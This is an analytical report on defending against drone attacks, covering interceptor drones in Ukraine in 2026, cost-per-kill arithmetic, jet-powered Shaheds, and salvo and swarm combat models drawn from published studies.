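A $4 million Patriot missile costs 80 times as much as a $50,000 Shahed drone. One analyst told Military Times (2026) that, by some estimates, the Gulf states may spend $20 to $28 on defence for every dollar Iran spends on drones. Critics of expensive missiles conclude from such ratios that the defender will run out of money or missiles first.

Peter Mitchell, a US Army air defence officer, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that an interceptor's price should be compared with the loss it prevents, rather than with the price of the drone it destroys. A $4 million missile is cheap if it saves a $2.5 billion destroyer and its crew. Hoffmann makes the same point about a radar worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

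For a single decision to fire, Mitchell is right, and the price of the drone makes no difference. Suppose a drone has a 50 percent chance of destroying a $300 million radar, and a $4 million Patriot missile would stop it nine times out of ten. Firing prevents an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.9 × $300 million = $135 million, far more than the missile costs. If the same drone were heading for an empty $200,000 shed, firing would prevent an expected loss of only $90,000, and the commander should let it through.

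If missiles are scarce, a Patriot fired at a drone today may not be available when a ballistic missile arrives next week. Park writes in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that there are no good alternatives to Patriot and THAAD against ballistic missiles. The real loss from firing at the drone is therefore the damage the ballistic missile would do. Commanders already seem to reason this way. Winkie and Cohen cite an NBC News report that American forces were letting some Iranian projectiles fall on empty parts of their bases to save interceptors.

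Over months, production rates and the cost-exchange ratio decide whether the defence can last. Ukraine destroyed more than 8,000 Russian drones and missiles in October 2026, or about 260 a day, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day*. If Ukraine fired one Patriot at each, the 2,000 that Lockheed Martin hopes to make in a year would last about eight days. Ukraine would then have no Patriots left, even if each shot had prevented a loss greater than $4 million. More money would not solve this quickly, because a new Patriot takes about three and a half years from contract to delivery.

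Mitchell accepts much of this. He agrees that using a Patriot against a $500 drone is unsustainable and wants cheaper weapons for that job as soon as possible. But he worries that governments will apply the same reasoning to ballistic missiles, for which no cheap defence exists, and buy too few Patriots. The critics' case is strong for drones but weak for ballistic missiles, so an army needs both kinds of weapon and a way to assign each target to the right one. FPRI (2025), an American foreign policy institute, argues that this depends on forces sharing their radar data, so that any suitable weapon can fire at a target that any sensor has found. A commander would then less often have to fire a Patriot at a drone that a nearby helicopter could have shot down if its crew had known about it.

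## How do interceptor drones work, and how well have they done?

An interceptor drone costs a few thousand dollars and can reach a target 20 km or more from its launch site, far beyond the range of the other defences that are cheap to fire. In the first half of 2026 interceptors brought down a growing share of Russia's propeller-driven Shahed-type drones. Russia then began sending large numbers of jet-powered ones, which most interceptors were too slow to catch.

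### From detection to impact

An interception usually begins with a ground radar, which can find a drone tens of kilometres away and measure its height. The radar also tracks the interceptor, so the crew can watch both drones on one screen, as Ukrainska Pravda's *Hunting Shahed and Orlan UAVs* (2026) describes. Ukraine's network also uses cameras and microphones, according to Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no 'antidote' to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026). The microphones detect the noise of a Geran-2's piston engine and track the direction it is flying.

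Microphones are less useful against faster drones, which travel further before their sound arrives. Sound takes about 15 seconds to travel 5 km. In that time, a Geran-2 at 180 km/h moves roughly 700 m and a jet drone at 450 km/h moves 1.8 km.

Dozens of radars send data to situation centres, where officers from different units decide which crew or weapon should deal with each incoming drone. Every interceptor crew has its own zone and consists of a pilot, a navigator who follows the target on radar, a technician who prepares the interceptor and often an engineer who fits the explosive.

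A crew can launch a quadcopter such as the Sting within a minute of putting it on the pad, and can send up dozens in a short time. Winged interceptors take about 15 minutes to prepare, plus about another 15 to reload the catapult. They fly at only 160 to 180 km/h but can stay up for more than an hour, so crews use them mainly against slow reconnaissance drones. They can also land and fly again if they find nothing, and one unit flew the same aircraft 50 times. Landing a quadcopter full of explosives is dangerous, so a crew usually loses it whether or not it hits its target.

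The navigator guides the pilot towards the target until it appears in the interceptor's camera. Reuters' *Inside Ukraine's drive to defeat the dreaded Shahed drone* (2026) reports that the crew has only a few minutes before the Shahed leaves radar range. The pilot then aims for the warhead in the Shahed's nose and sets off the interceptor's charge beside or just ahead of it. A Shahed that is only knocked off course may fall and explode on the ground. On some interceptors, a computer steers the final approach.

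### Where interceptions fail

Nobody has published a count of failures by stage, but crews' accounts suggest that most happen before the pilot sees the target. A platoon commander named Borys told Reuters that his crews once launched ten interceptors in a night and did not find a single Shahed. On a foggy night in March, they gave up because the cameras showed nothing.

Once a pilot can see a Shahed, the rest of the interception is easier. One crew interviewed for UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian interceptor drones tear through Russian Shahed swarms with 95% kill rate* called the Shahed big and clumsy, and said they lost at most one drone in ten. This estimate comes from a successful crew and may leave out nights when they found nothing to chase.

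Russia has made both stages harder. Some Shaheds now fly as low as 100 m, where trees and hills hide them from radar. A company commander told Ukrainska Pravda that they can appear almost overhead without showing on the screen. Others have a rear-facing camera and swerve when an interceptor approaches. Near the front, crews must keep moving their radars to protect them from attack, and radars with overlapping coverage interfere with one another.

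Results also vary widely between crews. Pavlo Yelizarov, the Air Force's deputy commander for short-range air defence, said in Ukrainska Pravda's *Given the choice of a drone or a tank* (2026) that the Air Force had more than 300 interceptor crews. Of these, 66 had each shot down more than ten Shaheds that year, while 170 had shot down none. In one region, 24 of the 28 crews had no kills.

Yelizarov blamed poor organisation and training. Yurii Ihnat, an Air Force spokesman, replied that many of the crews were new and still waiting for equipment (Romanenko, 2026, *Ukraine's Air Force explains rate of Shahed UAV interception*). Both agreed that a crew can do almost nothing without radar data, so some of the 170 crews may have had competent pilots with no targets on their screens.

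Remote control eases the shortage of skilled pilots. The best pilots can now fly interceptors in several regions over the internet, switching between video feeds, while local teams prepare the drones. This doesn't help where radar coverage is missing.

### Why an interceptor should start ahead

A chase from behind depends on the difference between the two speeds:

**time to catch the target = distance behind it / (interceptor's speed − target's speed)**

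Suppose an interceptor flies at 300 km/h and starts 5 km behind its target.

| Target | Target's speed | Time to catch it | Distance the interceptor flies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geran-2 (propeller) | 180 km/h | 2.5 minutes | 12.5 km |
| Geran-3 (jet), at its slowest | 280 km/h | 15 minutes | 75 km |
| Geran-4 (jet) | 350 to 500 km/h | Never | – |

The Sting has a range of about 25 km, which it covers in five minutes at that speed. To close a 5 km gap in that time, it must fly 60 km/h faster than its target, so it can't catch a target with a 5 km lead flying faster than 240 km/h. A small increase in the target's speed can make an interceptor useless. A specialist at the Ukrainian charity Come Back Alive told Reuters that the first model to destroy a Shahed, in early 2025, became ineffective after four months because Russia raised the Shahed's speed from 170 to more than 200 km/h.

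An interceptor can still hit a faster drone if it starts ahead of the drone. Suppose a radar finds a jet drone 30 km before the point where it will pass closest to an interceptor crew. At 450 km/h, the jet reaches that point in four minutes. If the crew needs one minute to launch, a 300 km/h interceptor has three minutes to fly, enough for 15 km. The crew can protect a strip reaching about 15 km to either side. A Geran-2 would take ten minutes to arrive, which gives the interceptor time to fly its full 25 km range, so the strip would reach 25 km to either side. An army therefore needs about two-thirds more crews to guard the same line against jets than against Geran-2s.

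Meeting the target head-on leaves little time to aim. If the camera picks up the jet drone at 1 km, the interceptor hits or misses within five seconds. A pilot chasing a Geran-2 from behind has about 30 seconds and can often try again after a miss, which isn't possible against the jet drone.

In the winter of 2025–26, eight Ukrainian companies said their interceptors were ready for jet drones, but combat showed that speed alone was not enough to catch them (Mukhina, 2026, *Combat shows speed alone can't catch Russia's jet-powered drones*).

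### Prices, output and crews

On Ukraine's official marketplace for military technology, an interceptor usually cost between $1,140 and $2,275 in March 2026. Other official figures are higher. A defence ministry adviser gave an average of up to $3,000 in NV's *P1-Sun interceptors shot down over 3,000 Shahed drones in 2026* (2026), and President Volodymyr Zelensky gave $3,000 to $5,000 in late 2025. Prices may have fallen, or the higher figures may include more equipment. None of these figures covers the radar, the vehicle or the crew's pay.

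The Sting, made by Wild Hornets, and the P1-Sun, made by Skyfall, are two of the main Ukrainian types. The makers of Merops, the best-known American type, tested and improved it in Ukraine with the army's help. It is much more expensive than the Ukrainian types. Unmanned Aerial's *The Economics of Shooting Down a Drone With Another Drone* reports that the US Army bought 13,000 Merops interceptors during the war with Iran at about $15,000 each, which would come to $195 million. The article's arithmetic is unreliable elsewhere, so the price is only a rough guide.

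Ukraine made 100,000 interceptors in 2025, an average of 274 a day, according to its National Security and Defense Council (*Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025*, 2026). Zelensky put the January 2026 figure at about 1,000 a day, while UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine started 2026 with record anti-Shahed drone production* (2026) gives 1,500. In May, Andrii Hrytseniuk, head of the government's defence technology incubator Brave1, said that Ukraine could make more than 2,000 a day (TWZ, *Inside Ukraine's Interceptor Drone Innovations Swatting Down Thousands Of Russian Shaheds*). His figure is for capacity, so actual output may have been lower.

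About 1,000 crews of three or four people, or 3,000 to 4,000 soldiers in total, were flying interceptors across all the armed services in April 2026. Factories were making roughly one or two interceptors per crew per day at the time. Some crews can use ten in a night, but many had no kills. Trained crews with good radar data were therefore probably scarcer than interceptors that spring.

### What a kill costs

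Ihnat told Romanenko that interceptors accounted for half of all the drones that Ukraine shot down during the Russian attack of 30 April. This published Air Force figure covers one attack and does not measure how many interceptors the crews launched for each kill. It is therefore different from the 50 percent success rate sometimes quoted for experienced crews.

Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council says interceptor drones succeed in more than 60 percent of missions. C4ISRNET's *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026) quotes Zelensky giving Fox News the same figure, while UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's interceptor drones now account for 30% of air defense kills* reports that he said 68 percent. All three figures come from the Ukrainian government and may rest on the same data, so they do not confirm one another. It is also unclear whether officials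 count a launch that never finds a target as a mission.

If one hit destroys the target, the cost per kill works out as follows:

| Price of interceptor | 68% succeed | 60% succeed | 30% succeed | 10% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $2,900 | $3,300 | $6,700 | $20,000 |
| $5,000 | $7,400 | $8,300 | $16,700 | $50,000 |
| $15,000 (Merops) | $22,100 | $25,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |

A Geran-2 costs Russia about $35,000, according to a CSIS estimate cited by Reuters. Interceptors that cost $2,000 each are cheaper per kill than their target if at least one in 17 succeeds, so doubt about the official success rate hardly matters for Ukraine's cheapest models. It does matter for Merops, which must succeed at least 43 percent of the time to cost less per kill than a Geran-2.

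Borys went further and said that even 50 interceptors would be worth using on one Shahed. At $2,000 each they would cost $100,000, almost three times the Shahed's price. Like Mitchell, he was weighing the cost against what the Shahed might destroy.

### January to May: interceptors gain ground

*A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026), published by the Ukrainian data journalism site Texty, gives the best outline of the year. It reports, citing Ukrainian sources, that interceptor sorties rose by nearly 55 percent from February to March. No independent count of sorties exists, but the share of kills that the Air Force credited to interceptors also rose, from 30 percent at the end of February (Romanenko, 2026, *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*) to 40 percent by late April. In mid-May Hrytseniuk said that interceptors were destroying most Shaheds. Over Kyiv,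 interceptors' share of kills had already passed 70 percent in February.

The overall interception rate changed less. Ukraine stopped just over 85 percent of Russia's long-range drones in February and, according to its defence minister at the time, 90 percent in April. These figures imply that interceptors brought down about 26 of every 100 drones Russia launched in February and 36 in April. That is an increase of ten, but the total stopped rose by only about five. About half of the extra interceptor kills therefore replaced kills that other defences would have made. This saved missiles for other targets but did not protect any more buildings.

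Harasym and colleagues write that "by May" Ukrainian interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones of various types. If this is the total for the year so far, it is far too low. The defence ministry credited the P1-Sun alone with destroying more than 3,000 Shaheds by 23 April, and the defence minister claimed 33,000 drones of all types in March, as the Jerusalem Post reported.

The figure of 3,500 fits better as a count of the long-range drones that interceptors destroyed in May alone, though no official source confirms this. Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XVIII* (2026) gives 5,744 long-range drones for June, 23 percent fewer than in May, which implies about 7,500 that month. If Ukraine stopped nine in ten of these, and interceptors made half of the kills, then interceptors destroyed about 3,400.

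The claim that interceptors destroyed 33,000 drones in March is also uncertain. At 1,000 a day, factories would have made only 31,000 interceptors that month. Higher output could explain the gap, as could kills by the ordinary FPV drones that units fly against reconnaissance drones, but units may also overcount their kills.

Russia's heaviest attacks of the spring came in May, when it launched more than 1,300 Shaheds in one 24-hour period. Hrytseniuk said that Ukraine hit 97 percent of them. Launches fell in June. Harasym and colleagues treat this as a Ukrainian victory, but the Ukrainian Air Force suspected that Russia was sending more of its Shaheds to the front line instead, where they are harder to intercept. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Tests Four Interceptors to Counter Jet-Powered Geran Drones* (2026) suggests that Russia was also moving factory capacity from propeller drones to jets. If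 so, Russia may have changed its weapon because of the interceptors, but it did not give up the campaign.

### June to December: the jets arrive

Russia launched around 350 jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July, according to Harasym and colleagues. Janes (2026) also reports a sharp increase, quoting Ihnat as saying that Russia used five times as many in July as in June. Militarnyi reports that Russia had already launched 1,400 between January and early June, compared with 180 in the whole of 2025.

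Sources disagree on the July figures for all long-range drones. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is firing more missiles and drones than Ukraine can stop* (2026) counts 4,951 launched, of which Ukraine stopped 86.6 percent. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Ukrainian air defence intercepted over 5,300 aerial targets during large-scale attacks* (2026), counts 5,142 strike drones shot down, more than Euromaidan Press counts as launched. The ministry says Russia used over 9,000 drones and missiles, which would put the interception rate at about 60 percent. The two sources must be counting different things, perhaps because the ministry included attacks near the front.

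The figures for jet drones alone are clearer. They all come from Ukrainian officials, and they do not measure how well interceptor drones did because they cover every kind of defence.

| Period in 2026 | Jet drones launched | Share stopped | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | About 350 | Not published | Harasym and colleagues |
| July | About 1,500 | Not published | Harasym and colleagues |
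| September | 2,730 | About 55% | Zelensky |
| October | Not published | About two-thirds | Katola |
| One week in late November | About 1,100 | 77% | General Staff |
| Early December | Not published | At least 80% | Commander-in-chief |

The October figure, that a third of the jet drones got through, comes from *From laser to F-16 cannon* (Katola, 2026). Ukraine did slightly worse against one model, the Geran-4, stopping nearly 60 percent overall but as many as 80 percent in some attacks, according to *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia's Geran-4 jet drones* (Murdoch, 2026). Results vary widely between raids. On 30 September Ukraine stopped 146 of 174 jet drones, or 84 percent, compared with an average of 57 percent at the time, according to *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (NV, 2026).

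Ukraine was shooting down a much larger share of Russia's jet drones by November, but the danger on the ground had changed little because Russia was launching about 70 percent more of them per day than in September. About 41 a day got through in September. For the November week, Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, counts 255 that Ukraine did not shoot down, or about 36 a day.

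On 6 December the commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said that Ukraine could now stop at least 80 percent of jet drones and between 95 and 100 percent of ordinary Shaheds, depending on the weather. Fenbert (2026), in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*, also quotes him as saying that F-16 fighters bring down 40 percent of the jet drones and that the fighters' missiles are in short supply. This reliance on fighters suggests that interceptor drones have not yet solved the problem. His figure for ordinary Shaheds also looks high, since the General Staff reported 91 percent for drones other than jets in the November week.

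### Faster interceptors

Ukraine is responding with new interceptors. In August the defence minister said that four designs had potential against jet drones and that the next task was to make thousands of them. Alexa Spatium, a jet-powered interceptor, had recently entered service. By 22 September the STING S, a new model from the Sting's maker, had destroyed its first jet drones and was moving towards mass production, according to *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production* (Katola, 2026).

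On 1 November Militarnyi's *Upgraded ZIRKA Interceptor Drone Destroys Geran-5 at 400 km/h* (2026) reported another successful interception, at an altitude of 3,500 m. The first version of the ZIRKA could fly at just over 340 km/h, but its developers have not published the new version's speed. The report comes from the developers and describes only one kill, so it shows that such an interception is possible but doesn't show that crews can do it regularly.

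The delay was mostly in production. Yelizarov said in April that some interceptors could reach 700 km/h, faster than any Geran-4, yet in September nearly half of the jet drones still got through. A fast prototype is of little use until factories can make thousands and crews have radars that give them enough warning. Nobody has published a price, output figure or success rate for the new models. By estimates that Meduza cites, jet drones cost Russia several times as much as the old ones, so Ukraine can pay more for each interceptor and still spend less than Russia.

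### Russia's interceptors

Russia has begun to copy the idea. On 16 November it first used an interceptor called the Upyr-PVO against Ukrainian long-range drones, according to Militarnyi's *Russians Begin Using Upyr-PVO Drones to Intercept Ukrainian Long-Range UAVs* (2026). A pro-war Russian Telegram channel claimed four interceptions in four flights, 20 to 30 km from the launch site. The Upyr-PVO's top speed is 300 km/h, according to its makers, and its targets were flying at about 200 km/h. At top speed, it could catch them from 5 km behind in three minutes.

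Four successes are weak evidence, even if the claim is true. A weapon that works half the time has a 1 in 16 chance of succeeding four times in a row, and the channel had no reason to publicise failures. But the speeds are plausible, and they put Ukraine's propeller-driven drones in much the same position as Russia's Shaheds in 2025, so Ukraine may soon need faster drones, as Russia did.

### Pilots, computers and swarms

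Guidance ranges from fully manual to mostly automatic. The operator of the Upyr-PVO reportedly steered it by hand until impact. The ZIRKA's computer searches the video for Shahed-type drones up to 1 km away. Once the operator confirms the target, the computer follows it and the pilot adjusts only the closing speed. Meduza describes Ukrainian interceptors whose operators only had to launch them towards a Russian drone.

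Accounts differ on which kind is normal. Hrytseniuk told TWZ that Ukraine mostly keeps people "on the loop", where they can cancel an attack but the machine doesn't wait for their approval, and that this hits far more Shaheds. But in March the commander of one of the most successful interceptor companies said his battalion was expanding simple piloted systems first, because automation could still fail in bad weather. Piloted flight with computer help near the end is probably more typical than Hrytseniuk's answer suggests, since his job is to promote new technology and the commander was describing his own unit.

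There is no public evidence that interceptors have fought as a swarm. Militarnyi's *Vampire Bomber Drone Fends Off Attack by Four Russian Interceptor Drones* (2026) describes the closest case, in which four Russian FPV interceptors tried to ram a Ukrainian Vampire bomber drone from different directions, some coming out of the sun. Four human pilots could have coordinated this by radio, so the attack doesn't show that the interceptors acted as a swarm. Skyfall, the Vampire's maker, says that the bomber's pilots dodged the interceptors and that its propellers destroyed them.

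Ukrainian crews already share radar tracks through the situation centres, which is part of what an interceptor swarm would need. But each interceptor usually has its own pilot, and officers still divide up the targets. When hundreds of drones arrive together, the officers have only minutes to do this.

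## When does a defending swarm beat an attacking swarm?

A defending swarm wins if it has enough interceptors near the place under attack, sends at least one after every attacker, and has time to send another after each miss. Total numbers matter less, because an army can have twice as many interceptors as its enemy has attack drones and still lose a power station if most of those interceptors are somewhere else.

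### Lanchester's laws and the salvo equation

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, worked out two laws of combat during the First World War. Suppose A attackers fight D defenders, each attacker destroys *a* defenders per minute, and each defender destroys *d* attackers per minute.

- **Linear law:** the attackers win if a × A is greater than d × D. This fits a series of duels, in which extra fighters have to wait their turn.
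- **Square law:** the attackers win if a × A² is greater than d × D². This fits gun battles in which everyone can aim at anyone. The larger side benefits twice, because it has more people shooting and each of them faces fewer enemies.

If 100 fighters meet 50 of equal quality and fight to the end, the larger side has 50 left under the linear law and about 87 under the square law.

Both laws describe continuous fire, in which many small hits add up. Davis argues that drones instead arrive in salvos, that each does a lot of damage at once, and that the defender can shoot them down on the way. An interceptor that rams its target gets only one attempt, and a Geran usually can't shoot back. Davis would still apply Lanchester's laws when soldiers gather to storm a position, but not in the contested zone they must cross first.

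For salvos, the usual model comes from naval warfare. Warships came to rely on guided missiles instead of guns, as Armstrong (2005), in *A stochastic salvo model for naval surface combat*, explains, so a battle became a few large exchanges instead of a stream of shells. Hughes (1995), in *A salvo model of warships in missile combat*, subtracted the missiles a fleet can stop from the missiles fired at it. Adapted to drones, the equation is:

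**targets lost = (n × L − s × T) / h**

Here L is the number of launch crews, and n is the number of drones from each crew that would hit if nothing stopped them. T is the number of targets, s is the number of drones each target's defences can stop, and h is the number of hits needed to destroy a target. If the result is negative, the defender loses nothing.

### Why a slightly larger raid does much more damage

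In a simple example, ten crews each launch ten drones at eight power stations. Each station's defences can stop ten drones, and five hits shut a station down. The defences stop 80 of the 100 drones, and the other 20 shut down four stations. If the attacker adds two crews, it launches a fifth more drones but twice as many get through, and those 40 shut down all eight stations.

| Drones in the raid | Stopped | Leakers | Stations lost |
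|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 4 |
| 120 | 80 | 40 | 8 |

The same threshold helps a defender who is close to it. Against 100 drones, raising the defence's capacity from 80 to 100 saves all the stations.

The equation applies to drones that reach the same defences together, so the share stopped need not fall as national raids grow. Ukrainian officials reported hitting 97 percent of the Shaheds in one of Russia's heaviest attacks of spring 2026, but those Shaheds arrived over a whole day. National totals are therefore weak evidence of how close any one site came to saturation.

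*Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026) found a similar threshold in simulated battles between two swarms of armed drones. As the number of defenders increased, the attackers' chance of survival stayed high, then fell to almost nothing around a critical number of defenders. The defenders needed to outnumber the attackers. In one battle, 40 attackers destroyed all 40 defenders, which had the same weapons, because the attackers flew around the defenders, which then had to chase them from behind.

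In these simulations, doubling the defenders' rate of fire reduced the number of defenders needed by only about a third. This is close to the 29 percent reduction expected under the square law, which makes sense because these drones shoot repeatedly.

Weapon range also mattered. Clark and colleagues compare two drones for defending against 50 attackers, one with twice the rate of fire and the other with 50 percent more range. By their formula, the defence needs about 99 of the faster-firing drones or 83 of the longer-range ones, so the longer range is worth paying up to 20 percent more per drone. Below a minimum range, the defenders became nearly useless. An interceptor that rams its target has almost no weapon range and strikes only once, so these exact figures don't apply to it.

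### What coordination adds

In the salvo equation, the number of drones a defence can stop is fixed, but it actually depends on how the interceptors divide up their targets. For example, 100 attackers might face interceptors that each have a 50% chance of success.

If 100 interceptors each take a different attacker, 50 attackers get through. If each interceptor picks an attacker at random, some attackers have several interceptors after them and about 37 have none. An attacker then survives each interceptor with a probability of 1 − 0.5/100, or 99.5 percent, so the expected number of leakers is:

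100 × 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 61

| How interceptors choose targets | Interceptors used | Leakers |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 100 | 61 |
| One per attacker | 100 | 50 |
| At random | 200 | 37 |
| Two per attacker, sent together | 200 | 25 |
| One per attacker, then one more for each survivor | 150 | 25 |

In the last row, the defence sends 100 interceptors, checks which attackers are still flying, and sends 50 more at those. This stops as many attackers as sending interceptors in pairs but uses a quarter fewer interceptors, because none are sent at attackers that are already destroyed. If the defence has time to keep repeating this, 200 interceptors are enough on average to stop all 100 attackers, whereas 200 sent in pairs let 25 through.

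This is the technical case for an interceptor swarm. Interceptors that choose targets at random would need about 277 launches to cut the number of attackers that get through to 25. At $2,000 each, they would cost $554,000, compared with $300,000 for the 150 that check first. Spread across those 150, the $254,000 saving would justify spending up to about $1,700 per interceptor on swarm equipment.

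But officers in Ukraine's situation centres already divide up the targets, so its interceptors do not choose at random. If those officers would otherwise send pairs, the equipment is worth only about $670 per interceptor. It may help more by reducing the number of pilots needed. If each interceptor needs its own pilot, sending one interceptor after each of 100 simultaneous attackers takes 100 free pilots. With fewer pilots, a smaller attack can saturate the defence, however many interceptors are in storage.

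### Time for another try

Checking whether one interceptor has hit before launching another takes time, and defenders have less time against faster drones. Suppose a radar detects the raid 30 km away, the drones fly straight towards the interceptor crews, and the interceptors fly at 300 km/h. Suppose also that the crews need a minute to launch, and another minute after each attempt to check the result and launch again.

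If the attackers are Geran-2s flying at 180 km/h, the interceptors meet them about 17 km out, then at 9 km and again at 3.5 km. Three attempts reduce 100 attackers to 12 or 13. If the attackers are jet drones flying at 450 km/h, the first attempt comes at 9 km and the second at only 600 m, so the defence effectively gets one attempt and 50 of the 100 get through.

Four times as many jets get through as slower drones, even with the same assumed chance of a hit per interceptor, which is optimistic for a head-on approach. The defender can reduce that number to 25 by sending two interceptors at each jet from the start, but this takes 200 interceptors, more than the 175 used in three attempts against the slower drones. A radar that detected the jets earlier, at 60 km, would also help by leaving time for another attempt.

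### Simulated swarm battles

The most detailed recent test of coordination is *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (Allen, 2026), from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, an American military research centre. Allen simulated 8 to 12 drones attacking four to eight sites defended by 10 to 16 interceptors, always with at least as many interceptors as attackers. The interceptors flew at 250 to 290 km/h and the attackers at 160 to 200 km/h. In the harder version, each attacker made one to three sudden turns on the way.

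Allen compared three tactics. The simplest sent each interceptor after the nearest attacker. The next spread the interceptors out by giving a reward of 1 for the first interceptor assigned to an attacker but only 0.1 for the second, minus a small penalty for distance. The most advanced used game theory to plan each interceptor's path, assuming the attackers would respond as effectively as possible.

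| Tactic | Attackers stopped | Raids in which every attacker was stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Chase the nearest | 80.2% | 14.6% |
| Spread out to cover every attacker | 99.0% | 94.6% |
| Game theory | 99.1% | 96.8% |

A defence that stops 80 percent of attackers usually lets through at least one in a raid of ten. If each attacker had an independent 80 percent chance of being stopped, the defence would stop all ten in only 11 percent of raids. For a target that one drone can destroy, the last column is the better measure.

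Nearly all the improvement came from spreading the interceptors out, which needs only a simple assignment method like the auction described earlier. Game theory added 2.2 percentage points. It might add more against attackers that watch the interceptors and dodge, but Allen's attackers could not see the interceptors.

The simulation also favoured the defence in other ways. A central computer tracked every drone and could always communicate with the defending ones. All the drones flew at the same height, the interceptors were always faster than the attackers, and a close approach from behind counted as a kill. Allen left out faster attackers because the simulation could not model head-on interceptions realistically. The results therefore apply much better to propeller-driven Shaheds than to jet-powered drones.

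Poor sensing may weaken a defence more than the lack of game theory does. Pandey and Muniraj (2026), in *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty*, simulated six defenders against ten attackers, with 5,000 runs for each kind of sensing. Software ranked the attackers partly by how soon each would reach the protected zone, and reassigned defenders as new information arrived. The defenders stopped 99.9 percent of attackers with perfect sensing and 85.6 percent when sensors sometimes missed drones or misjudged their positions. Ukrainian crews report the same weakness, since most of their failures seem to happen before the pilot sees the target.

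These defenders had two large advantages over real interceptors. Their top speed was at least 3.5 times the attackers' top speed, whereas a Sting flies about 1.7 times as fast as a Geran-2. They also survived each interception and could attack again, while six interceptors that ram their targets could stop at most six of the ten attackers.

Interceptors can also cooperate against a single target. In *Shepherd Grid Strategy* (2025), several interceptors surround an evasive drone before one of them strikes it. The method succeeded in more than 95 percent of simulations, compared with 65 percent for traditional methods. But interceptors that are following one drone aren't available to stop others, so the method works better against a few valuable, agile attackers than against a mass raid.

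### One site or ten

So far we have assumed that the defender's interceptors are in the right place. The salvo equation assumes this too, because it adds up the defences of all eight power stations as if each could protect the others. If the stations are too far apart to do that, the attacker can send all 100 drones at one station, whose own defences stop ten. The other 90 get through, although the country's total defences are unchanged.

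To protect ten distant sites fully, the defender needs a complete defence at each. Stopping 100 attackers takes about 200 interceptors if each succeeds half the time and the crews can check after each attempt. At the prices given earlier, $2,000 for a Ukrainian interceptor and $35,000 for a Geran-2, the costs for one raid of 100 drones, worth $3.5 million, are:

| Defence | Interceptors | Cost | Defender's cost per dollar of attack drones |
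|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 200 | $400,000 | $0.11 |
| Ten sites, each fully defended | 2,000 | $4 million | $1.14 |
| The same, with $15,000 Merops interceptors | 2,000 | $30 million | $8.57 |
| Ten sites that share a mobile reserve | 380 | $760,000 | $0.22 |

With the cheap interceptors, the defender spends 11 cents in an engagement for every dollar the attacker spends, but $1.14 to be ready for that attack at every site. The attacker gains the cost advantage once the defender has nine sites to protect. Radars and crews at every site would raise the defender's costs further.

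But the defender keeps the interceptors it doesn't launch, so after the raid it has to replace only the 200 it used. If the attacker sends ten such raids, it spends $35 million. The defender spends $4 million at first and $3.6 million on replacements between raids, or about 22 cents for each dollar the attacker spends. This advantage lasts only while the stored interceptors remain useful, and a faster Russian drone can make a large stock obsolete before the defender uses it.

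Near the front, the defender can spend more than the attacker even at a single site. If $2,000 interceptors succeed 50 percent of the time, each kill costs $4,000 on average, eight times the price of a basic FPV drone.

An interceptor that flies twice as far can protect four times the area, so some of the ten sites could share a defence. Attacking drones that cross a country also pass over other defending crews on the way. If those crews stop half the raid, a site needs only half as many interceptors.

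A mobile reserve saves even more. In the last row of the table, each site has 20 interceptors, and another 180 move to wherever the raid is heading. If the defender tracks Geran-2s over their last 300 km, it has 100 minutes to respond, enough for trucks at 60 km/h to travel 100 km. Jet drones at 450 km/h leave only 40 minutes, enough for the trucks to travel 40 km. The attacker can also change course late, or split the raid so that the defender has to divide the reserve.

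Remote pilots can switch between regions faster than trucks can move interceptors, so they could serve as a national reserve, with cheap interceptors stationed at each site. This division makes sense if trained crews are scarcer than interceptors.

### Decoys

If the defence can't tell unarmed decoys from armed drones, it spends as much shooting down a decoy as an armed drone. With interceptors that cost $4,000 per kill, shooting down any decoy cheaper than that costs the defender more than the decoy cost the attacker.

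Suppose a decoy costs $3,500, a tenth as much as a Geran-2. An attacker with $3.5 million could send 90 armed drones and 100 decoys instead of 100 armed drones. Against 200 interceptors sent out together, 25 armed drones get through in the raid without decoys. With decoys, the interceptors have to cover 190 targets, and about 44 armed drones get through. If the defender recognises half the decoys and ignores them, that number falls to about 35. However, any armed drone the defender mistakes for a decoy gets through unopposed.

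Soon's *Drone Swarming Tactics in a Contested Environment* examined decoys in a simulation based on Ukraine's Sumy region, with 256 combinations of settings and 50 runs of each. Each ten-percentage-point improvement in telling decoys from armed drones multiplied the defender's odds of success by about 1.45, so a defender with an even chance would rise to 59 percent after one improvement and 68 percent after two. The attacker did best with 30 to 40 percent decoys and by concentrating on one or two directions, and this mattered more than sheer numbers. The simulated defenders used missiles that cost about 100 times as much as the drones, so decoys may matter less where interceptors are cheap.

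### What happens when both sides grow

Drone production is rising on both sides, so it matters who benefits if attackers and defenders both double their forces. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found that growth can help the attacker at first and the defender later.

Their model of a ground invasion shows why. A defender spreads its forces evenly over ten points because it doesn't know where the attack will come. The attacker concentrates, but crowding limits it to 100 units at each point, and each defending unit can hold off two attacking units. If both sides have the same total force, the formula gives:

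| Total force on each side | Defenders at each point | Attackers that break through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 80 |
| 200 | 20 | 120 |
| 300 | 30 | 120 |
| 400 | 40 | 80 |
| 500 | 50 | 0 |

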